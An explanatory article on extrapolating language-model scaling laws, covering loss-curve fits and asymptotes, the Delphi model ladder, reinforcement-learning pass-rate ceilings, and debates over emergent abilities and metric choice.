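# Does AI capability measured at small scale predict behaviour at very large scale?

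## What is measured, and what is "the limit of scale"?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers have made them more capable largely by making them bigger and training them longer. The biggest training runs cost too much to repeat, so a developer usually trains a series of small models first, fits a curve to their results and uses it to predict how a larger model will perform. Forecasters extend similar curves years ahead. Some arguments go further and consider what a model would do if its size grew without bound. These inferences need different amounts of support from the data, but people use the same few terms ("scale", "the limit", "emergent") for all of them.

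### The quantities, and one ladder

"Scale" can mean a model's number of parameters, its number of training tokens, or its training compute. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training tokens are the pieces of text, words or parts of words, that the model is trained on. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ordinary language models need about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade off model size against the number of training tokens.

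Delphi, a set of models from the open research project Marin, is an example of a ladder of models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used twelve of its rungs, from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, with models of 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The model on the top rung was trained on about 600 billion tokens (6 × 25 billion × 600 billion is $9\times10^{22}$, close to the stated budget). *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, one rung down, has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. The top rung has a single model, but each lower rung has three that differ only in their random seed, which gives some idea of how much a result depends on chance.

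Training drives down the loss. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A token with probability one half costs 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms; a token with probability one in a hundred costs 4.61. The loss is the average surprise over $n$ tokens of text that the developers kept out of training:

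$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Lower is better. Zero would require text with no uncertainty in it, and human writing always has some.

Most people care more about a downstream score, which is a model's result on a task. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, measures accuracy as the share of final answers that are right. On Delphi, this accuracy behaves quite unlike a loss. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured between 0.5% and 2% on every rung below $10^{22}$ FLOP, and 25.9% on the top rung. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one small model in the set, accuracy stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP even while the probabilities behind the answers improve smoothly.

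Plots of such results nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, because the range of compute is too wide for an ordinary axis. Delphi spans a factor of about 33,000, and on an ordinary axis every scale but the largest would fall in the leftmost tenth. The axis also affects how abrupt a change looks. A climb between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP takes up about the last fifth of Delphi's logarithmic axis, but nine tenths of the ordinary one. A straight line on the logarithmic axis means that each further equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor, such as ten.

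### Three meanings of "the limit"

Most practical forecasting concerns the next model, which is ten to a thousand times larger than any on the ladder. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the raw compute of a frontier training system at about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in a little under two years and a thousandfold in about five and a half. The largest models on open ladders, however, use far less compute than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took around $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. That is roughly two hundred times the compute of Delphi's top rung.

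In the mathematical sense, the limit of scale is the value that a curve approaches as scale grows without bound, also called its asymptote. No model can be measured at this limit, so its value comes from the formula chosen to describe the curve. When several quantities grow, someone must also choose which goes to infinity first. Strictly, a claim that scaling alone could never produce some ability is a claim about this limit.

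Money, chips, electricity and text also set a practical limit on scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 would support training runs of $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP, if a run lasts two to nine months. The forum version of *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also considers chip manufacturing, data and latency, and concludes that runs of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, will likely be feasible by then.

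This ceiling rises over time, though possibly more slowly than it used to. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger clusters take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and sites above a gigawatt tend to take several. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still treats continued growth to 2030 as feasible, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the credible reasons for a slowdown.

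An invented example shows how little a successful forecast of the next model reveals about the asymptote. Let $C$ be compute in multiples of the smallest rung, and take two loss curves:

$$L_A = 1 + 2C^{-0.1} \qquad\qquad L_B = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1 + C/10^{12}} + 2C^{-0.1}$$

| Compute (smallest rung = 1) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| $10^4$, top of the ladder | 1.796 | 1.796 |
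| $10^7$, the next model | 1.399 | 1.399 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.126 | 0.876 |
| without bound | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a developer fits curve A to the ladder, trains a model a thousand times larger than the largest in the ladder, and finds the forecast correct to three decimal places. Curve B would have passed the same test, because at that size the two curves differ by about five millionths of a nat, which is too little to measure, even though one curve ends at twice the loss of the other.

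Curve B's bend was put in by hand, where no one could observe it. But the reason to prefer curve A is a belief that nothing new happens at larger scales, and that belief did not come from the thousandfold test. How much the difference matters also depends on who is asking. If the practical ceiling is $10^9$, the disagreement between the curves will never affect anyone's plans.

Conversely, someone who knew for certain that curve A ends at a loss of 1 would still know almost nothing about the next model, because the part of the loss above that floor shrinks tenfold only when compute grows ten-billion-fold.

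### Scaling experiments and trends over time

Delphi is a scaling experiment, in which the developers hold one recipe fixed and vary only scale. A learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that suits a short run may not suit a long one, so Marin Community defines the recipe as a rule that sets the configuration for each compute budget and lowers the learning rate as the number of tokens grows. If that rule stopped working well at some size, that failure would make the curve bend there.

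A plot of scores against release dates doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Between one flagship model and the next, a developer changes the compute, the algorithms, the data and the post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant). The forum version of *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* attributes a significant portion of recent improvement to growth in compute, which implies that other changes also contributed.

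That remainder can matter more than scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list 14 tasks on which Google's LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion) performed near random. Google's PaLM did better than random on these tasks with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. They suggest that better data and differences in architecture may explain this, but testing the two separately would have been too expensive.

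A trend over time may still predict the next release reasonably well, as long as the mixture of causes behind it persists. Forecasts that extend a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, depend on this. But such a trend cannot isolate the effect of scale. Families of released models in several sizes fall between these trends and clean ladders, which are rare. Of the five families that van Adrichem and colleagues examined, only Delphi is explicitly a ladder with one data recipe, and they call the scarcity of open ladders the main limitation of their forecasting study.

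### What a model can do, and what a test elicits

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, which a model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each state of the puzzle and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle on which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier, lower-scoring model, solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed the history.

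Smaller choices also affect measured capability. On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues count a response as wrong if it lacks the marker that should precede the final number. Each prompt shows the format in five worked examples, but a model that reasoned correctly and left out the marker would still score zero.

A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that techniques developed after training can change the results. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. A test that fails to draw out a capability gives false zeros to the smaller models in a ladder, and a technique that only the larger models can use produces a rise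 that a different test might not show.

### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". On their plots, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. They collected cases from earlier work, of which these are a few:

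| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from written intermediate steps, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | $8.9\times10^{19}$ | 40 million |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 13 billion |
| Gain from step-by-step reasoning, maths word problems | LaMDA | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | 68 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 topics | GPT-3 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 175 billion |
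| Word in Context, judging word meanings | PaLM | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | 540 billion |

These thresholds describe particular models of that period. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that better data or training can give smaller models the same ability, and that instruction-following, which first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, soon appeared in a model with 11 billion.

Word in Context is the most instructive row. GPT-3 failed the test at its largest size, and its developers wondered whether the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They proposed a model of comparable size with a different architecture. PaLM then succeeded at 540 billion parameters without that change. Flat performance across every model measured until then had been a poor guide to how a model trained with eight times as much compute would perform.

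CSET points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper's argument relies on both. Wei and colleagues infer too quickly that because an ability is missing from small models, nobody can predict it by simply extrapolating those models' performance. Unpredictability concerns what somebody could have known from the smaller models, whereas suddenness is the shape of a curve on a given axis, with a given spacing of models. PaLM's climb on Word in Context, for example, falls between a model of 62 billion parameters and one of 540 billion, with none in between.

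Delphi's GSM8K performance rises suddenly with scale, but the rise was still predictable. Using models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the top budget, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the top model's score of 25.9% to within three percentage points. Their forecast also used the small models' performance with partial help, which raised their scores above the floor. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. The top model already existed, so this was a test on held-out data rather than a prediction made in advance. The result here supports the narrow 2022 claim that extrapolating the scores themselves fails, but contradicts the broader claim that the ability was unforeseeable.

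Gradual change can be unpredictable too. The invented curve B never jumps. Its extra descent spreads over several tenfold steps of compute, yet nobody could have predicted it from the ladder alone. Forecasters have also missed real progress that looked gradual, though they were predicting across time, not scale. The Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt has run forecasting competitions with real money at stake. According to CSET, the researchers who took part in 2021 dramatically underestimated how language models would perform on certain tasks in 2022. Such an error doesn't require a jump, only faster progress than the forecasters assumed. Their predictions a year later, for 2023, were much more accurate.

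## How far can training curves be extrapolated, and do they reveal where they end?

Training loss has the best record of the quantities that developers extrapolate. It falls smoothly across many orders of magnitude of compute, whereas benchmark scores can stall or even get worse as models grow. Developers use loss curves to decide how big a model to train and how much text to train it on. The usual formula for these curves also gives an estimate of the loss at unlimited scale, but the evidence for that estimate is much weaker than the evidence for forecasts of larger models' loss.

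### The formula and how researchers fit it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses with one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added because a finite model has too few parameters to capture every regularity in text. With the fitted exponent of about 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut this term by a little over half. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by limited training text, and ten times as many tokens cut it by a little under half.

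$E$ is the formula's asymptote, the loss that remains as the other two terms approach zero. Researchers usually interpret it as the uncertainty in the text itself. Its value depends on the kind of text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so it isn't a constant of language.

Each training run yields only one loss, the sum of all three terms, so researchers have to estimate the terms from how the loss changes across runs. Over a limited range, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor can look much like one that falls slowly toward a low floor.

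Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) describe the fitting procedure in *Chinchilla Scaling*. An optimiser adjusts the five constants until the logarithms of the predicted losses are close to those of the observed losses. It measures the errors with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the optimiser starts from 4,500 different combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

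### Delphi's forecast

In 2026 Will Held and the Marin community fitted a scaling law to Delphi models trained with up to about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP. They used it to forecast the final loss of the largest Delphi model, at $10^{23}$ FLOP, and published the forecast before that run had finished. According to the Delphi documentation on Hugging Face, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the run used about 300 times more compute than the largest model in the fit.

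Loss changes slowly, so a small percentage error can be less impressive than it sounds. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the 2022 models give a loss of 2.41 nats at the lower budget and 2.03 at the higher one. By this rough estimate, an error of 0.2% is about 0.004 nats, or a hundredth of the fall that Held and the Marin community had to predict. Delphi used different text and a different tokenizer, so its figures will differ, but the forecast was clearly much better than a guess that the loss would barely move.

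Other collections of models have been harder to predict. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted the standard formula to the runs that used less compute in five published collections, then used it to predict roughly the tenth that used the most. The typical error ranged from about 2% to 10%. Some of these collections include models trained on far more text per parameter than is efficient, or on the same text many times. Delphi's forecast had an easier target, a model whose size and amount of training text were chosen to get the lowest loss from its compute budget.

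Marin has since registered a second forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model trained with the same compute. This type of model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The actual loss was reportedly lower than the forecast (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

### What had to stay fixed

All Delphi models use the same tokenizer, optimiser, type of architecture, and mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. Their learning-rate schedules also have the same shape, with the rate rising over the first tenth of the run and falling to zero over the last fifth.

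Marin's rule sets a lower learning rate for longer runs. One part of the rule multiplies the rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 600 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the rate to about a fifth. If Marin had kept the small models' learning rate, the largest run would have followed a different recipe for the purposes of the fit.

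*Scaling with Collapse*, a study of whole training curves, independently supports this. After a simple rescaling, the loss curves of small and large models coincide, but only when developers have set the learning rate, batch size and similar settings optimally for the amount of data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) makes the same point historically, arguing that smooth scaling appeared once researchers had dealt with data supply, infrastructure, settings and numerical instability well enough that none of these held training back. On that account, a straight line on a scaling plot is partly an engineering achievement and may not continue at a size where a new bottleneck appears.

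The first widely used scaling laws were wrong because their training recipe suited some model sizes better than others. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. It advised training very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss had finished falling. In its formulas, the best model size grows as $C^{0.71}$, where $C$ is compute, so a thousand times more compute would call for a model 135 times larger but only about seven times as much text.

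Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which means about 32 times more of each. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier large model. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times as much training text (1.4 trillion tokens).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the causes of the disagreement that later replications found. Kaplan and colleagues had left the last layer out of their compute count and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of their parameter count. They also used the same length of warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) for every model, and did not tune the optimiser separately for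 each scale. The later decay of the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, turned out to matter little.

These problems arise in small models. Embeddings can make up much of a small network but very little of a large one. A long warm-up wastes a big share of a short run, which made small models seem to need more text than they did. As a result, the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really did. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolation depends on that slope. The line can therefore fit the small models very well and still predict the large one poorly.

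### Two laws that could not both continue

Kaplan and colleagues had already found a sign that their laws could not hold indefinitely. Their law for compute, assuming the best choice of model size at each budget, was

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.054}$$

where $C_c$ is a fitted constant. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 12%. There is no $E$ in this formula, so its asymptote is zero, which human writing rules out.

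The problem appears long before the predicted loss reaches zero. The same paper has a separate law for data, which gives the loss that a sufficiently large model reaches with a given number of tokens. Its recipe increases the amount of text only slowly as compute grows, roughly as $C^{0.29}$, so the loss under the data law also falls slowly. The loss under the compute law falls faster, so the two curves eventually cross. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text used.

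Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to break down before that point, which lay far beyond any model they had trained. They also warned that its location was highly sensitive to the exact exponents. If text instead grows as $C^{0.5}$, as Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended, the same data law falls about 1.7 times faster on a logarithmic plot and the crossing moves much further out. The contradiction showed that at least one law had to break down, but it gave a poor estimate of where.

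### Same runs, different endings

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to check how well the data determine the floor in the 2022 formula. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots on a published chart, reading each loss from its colour to within about 0.01. They then refitted the formula.

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
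| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, $N = 7\times10^{10}$ and $D = 1.4\times10^{12}$. The three terms add up as follows:

$$L_{2022} = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 \approx 1.921$$

$$L_{2024} = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.974$$

The predicted losses differ by 0.053 nats and the asymptotes by 0.124. The body of the 2022 paper gives rounded constants (1.69 for $E$, 0.34 and 0.28 for the exponents). With those, the predicted loss is 1.937, and the gaps are 0.037 and 0.127. With either set of constants, the two fits' asymptotes differ by more than twice as much as their predicted losses for the model that Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train.

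It is worth following the unrounded constants over a wider range, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | 2022 constants | 2024 constants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 70 billion | $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 700 billion | $5.9\times10^{25}$ | 1.806 | 1.886 | 0.080 |
| 7 trillion | $5.9\times10^{27}$ | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |
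| without bound | without bound | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

At a billion parameters, well inside the range of the fitted models, the two curves are too close to tell apart on the chart. A visible gap appears only at larger model sizes.

Because the curve is so flat here, a difference of a few hundredths of a nat corresponds to a lot of compute. Reaching a loss of 1.886 takes $5.9\times10^{25}$ FLOP with the 2024 constants but about $1.7\times10^{24}$ with the 2022 constants, less than a thirtieth as much.

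The refit is the better of these two fits. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed that their 2022 optimiser stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made further improvements too small to keep it running. Even unrounded, their constants fit the recovered data significantly worse than the refit's. Those constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, whereas the refit and the other two methods in the 2022 paper give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the 2022 advice on balancing model size and text was robust when they perturbed the analysis. That balance concerns models near the ones in the data, and several methods can estimate it without knowing the floor.

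Besiroglu and colleagues estimate $E$ at 1.82 instead of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.03. They calculated that error by resampling the 240 runs and refitting the formula, so it assumes the formula is correct. It doesn't account for the possibility that the curve bends outside the range of the data, and it may not cover all the constants that fit the data about equally well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the five-constant formula in much the usual way to four ladders, including Delphi and the runs recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

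Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The usual fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest achievable, so many other fits could do as well. To see how much spread remains when the fit is nearly perfect, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the possible constants into boxes and calculated, for each box, an error that no fit inside it could beat. By discarding boxes that couldn't contain the best fit and splitting the rest, they could prove how close a fit was to the best one. On an artificial ladder with a simpler, three-constant formula, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. For the five-constant formula on real ladders, the same proof needed too much computation at such tight tolerances. So nobody knows how much of the 14-to-146-fold spread would remain with better optimisation, though the artificial case suggests that some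 would.

Delphi is among the four ladders even though its own forecast did well. A forecast can succeed because the researchers chose a good fitting procedure, even when the runs alone would also have allowed other curves. And as with the invented curves A and B, a successful forecast cannot show which curve is right if the curves diverge only beyond the new point.

Theory could narrow the choice by supplying some of the constants independently. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data, $\beta$, from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the exponents measured in small models trained on simple children's stories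 and on Wikipedia text. It is still very uncertain whether the formula also works for the huge, varied datasets used to train frontier models. If it does, researchers would no longer have to fit $\beta$ together with $E$, and fewer floors would be compatible with the same curve.

### Where the standard formula breaks down

Better constants would not cure every problem. Bryant and Liu list three failures that come from the form of the equation.

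With very little data, the formula gives losses that are far too high. For a billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens, the 2022 constants give a loss of about 59 nats. A model that has learned nothing and treats all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely has a loss of only $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats. The real curve must therefore level off with very little data as well as with a lot.

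The formula also rules out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text, because the predicted loss always falls as $N$ grows with $D$ held fixed. It also uses $D$ for both the number of unique tokens and the number of tokens the model processes. These are equal only if the model sees all its training text just once, so the formula can't be used to compare fresh text with repeated text.

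The last two matter for very large models because good text is running short and developers have started to reuse it. The standard asymptote assumes that the supply of fresh text grows without bound along with the model. With a finite library, loss instead approaches the lowest value achievable with that library, which must be higher than $E$.

Bryant and Liu propose a replacement in which $D$ counts unique examples and $T$ counts all examples processed, repeats included:

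$$L = E + \frac{h\,(L_0 - E)}{1+h} \quad\text{with}\quad h = aN^{-\alpha} + bT^{-\beta} + cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of $h$ stand for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. When $h$ is large, the loss levels off at $L_0$, and when all resources are plentiful, the formula behaves much like the old one. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with more compute or more data.

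That is good evidence for the formula over the range they tested, but not for its limiting behaviour, which Bryant and Liu chose before looking for a formula that had it. They required, for example, that an infinitely large model with finite data and training be no better than an untrained one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues give a reason to doubt this requirement in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. They also found that larger models overfit a fixed set of text under existing recipes. But when they used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's parameters small, the loss kept falling as they added parameters. They took the asymptote of that curve as their estimate of the best the recipe could do.

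The two teams disagree about extrapolations, since neither trained an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues' experiments do show, however, that changing one setting can turn a curve that rises at large sizes into one that falls. Bryant and Liu themselves regard any single fit as conditional on the architecture, the data and the training recipe, including settings like this one. If so, such data can give an asymptote for each recipe but not a single one for language models in general.

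### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, most current models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Researchers measure performance in this stage by the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, and its ceiling may be easier to find than the floor of a loss curve.

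Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on such curves. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. $A$ and $B$ are not the same as the $A$ and $B$ in the loss formula. Compute here means how long one model trains, whereas Delphi's law relates separate models of different sizes.

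Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, closely matched the second half. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to 16,000 hours and successfully extrapolated it to 45,000. These extrapolations cover factors of two and just under three, compared with Delphi's 300.

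The fitted ceiling for the long run was 0.645. When a shorter run was repeated three times, its ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the margin of error was set at 0.02. Changing which part of the long run was fitted moved its ceiling only between 0.645 and 0.655. This ceiling looks much more reliable than the estimate of $E$.

However, the margin depends on the choice of a sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, $R = A - D/C^{B}$, to the same run, with $D$ as another fitted constant. The fitted ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score, when they used the hours from 1,500 to 50,000, and 0.74 when they started from 5,000 hours. They rejected the power law because the pass rate visibly levelled off near 0.65.

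Well past the midpoint, the sigmoid and the power law have the same shape, and the power law found the right ceiling when fitted only to the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The sigmoid did better because it also described the earlier climb. That is a real advantage in practice, but the evidence for which formula was right came from a run long enough to flatten. A team that stopped while the curve was still rising would have had to choose a formula on other grounds. The search also considered only ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80, so the sigmoid could not have returned 1.0. The chosen value is well inside that range, so the restriction probably made little difference here.

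This ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In early experiments by Khatri and colleagues, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer responses, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Smaller batches sometimes performed better at first but were then overtaken. Khatri and colleagues used the fitted ceiling mainly to spot such cases early and decide which recipe to use for a long run, which requires the ceilings to be in the right order but not exact.

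A follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), casts more doubt on whether the ceiling can be seen, reporting that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond most teams' compute budgets. It compares the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both had an average $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99 on the observed part of the runs. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and more variable in coding and planning. The log-linear law must eventually fail, because it has no ceiling and would predict a pass rate above 1, but over the range that most runs cover it fits about as well as the sigmoid.

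## How much of a sudden jump comes from the way the score is computed?

Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, while accuracy can stay near zero and then climb steeply, as it did for Delphi on GSM8K. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute much of this difference to the scoring. They define an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's outputs on a task. They argue that many published examples result from researchers' choice of metric, and that the models themselves may have improved gradually.

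### From a smooth loss to a jump in accuracy

The argument begins with a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

The power law is only an example, and any smooth decline in the loss would work as well. As the loss falls, the probability of the correct token, $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, rises smoothly towards 1.

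The second premise concerns the metric. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Let $L$ now stand for the length of the answer in tokens (not the loss, as in earlier formulas). If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^{L}$$

| Chance that each token is right | Accuracy, 10-token answer | Accuracy, 100-token answer |
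|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

When a model's error rate per token falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the share of 100-token answers it gets entirely right rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three.

The third premise is that other metrics lack this effect. Token edit distance, for example, counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly $L(1-p)$, which falls in proportion to the error per token. If all three premises hold, accuracy can jump without any sudden change in the model.

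Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit that token errors are not independent and that the error rate varies between tokens. They claim only that the formula gives curves that look like the published ones. They also say that having too few questions in a test or too few large models in a model family can exaggerate a jump.

### Longer answers move the rise but don't steepen it

On a logarithmic compute axis, there is a limit to how steep exact match can make a curve, however long the answers are, though the table could give the opposite impression. The following calculation extends the formula above and is not in the 2023 paper. It assumes independent errors, the same error rate for every token, and an error rate that falls as a power of compute.

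Let the error per token be $\varepsilon = kC^{-a}$, where $C$ is training compute and $k$ and $a$ are constants. For small errors,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)^{L} \approx e^{-L\varepsilon} = \exp\left(-LkC^{-a}\right)$$

Accuracy reaches 10% when $L\varepsilon = \ln 10 = 2.303$, and 90% when $L\varepsilon = -\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. The error per token has to fall by a factor of 21.9 between these two points, whatever $L$ is. Since the error falls as $C^{-a}$, the number of factors of ten in compute between 10% and 90% accuracy is

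$$\frac{\log_{10} 21.9}{a} \approx \frac{1.34}{a}$$

With $a = 0.5$, the rise spans 2.7 factors of ten, or almost 500 times more compute. Under this approximation, the width of the rise does not depend on the length of the answer. Making the answer ten times longer moves the whole rise to larger scale by $1/a$ factors of ten (two, in this example) without changing its shape. The approximation slightly overstates the width for short answers. Without it, the width is $1.29/a$ for ten tokens and $1.25/a$ for five, so shorter answers have a slightly steeper rise.

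A steeper rise therefore needs another cause. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites GPT-3 accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy should fall as a power of compute. Here it falls from 4.61 to 2.53 to 0.22. If compute grew in proportion to parameters, the exponent $a$ is about 0.8 over the first interval and 0.9 over the second, so a single smooth law comes close to fitting all three results. Three points with rounded model sizes are a weak test, but they don't require a break in the trend.

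The size of that exponent needs explaining. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the 2022 loss formula, the part of the loss above its floor falls with an exponent of about 0.18 when parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. If the error on digits fell at that rate, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would take more than a ten-million-fold increase in scale. GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% with little more than a tenfold increase. Exact-match scoring can explain why a steady fall in the error on digits looked abrupt, but not why that error fell so much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

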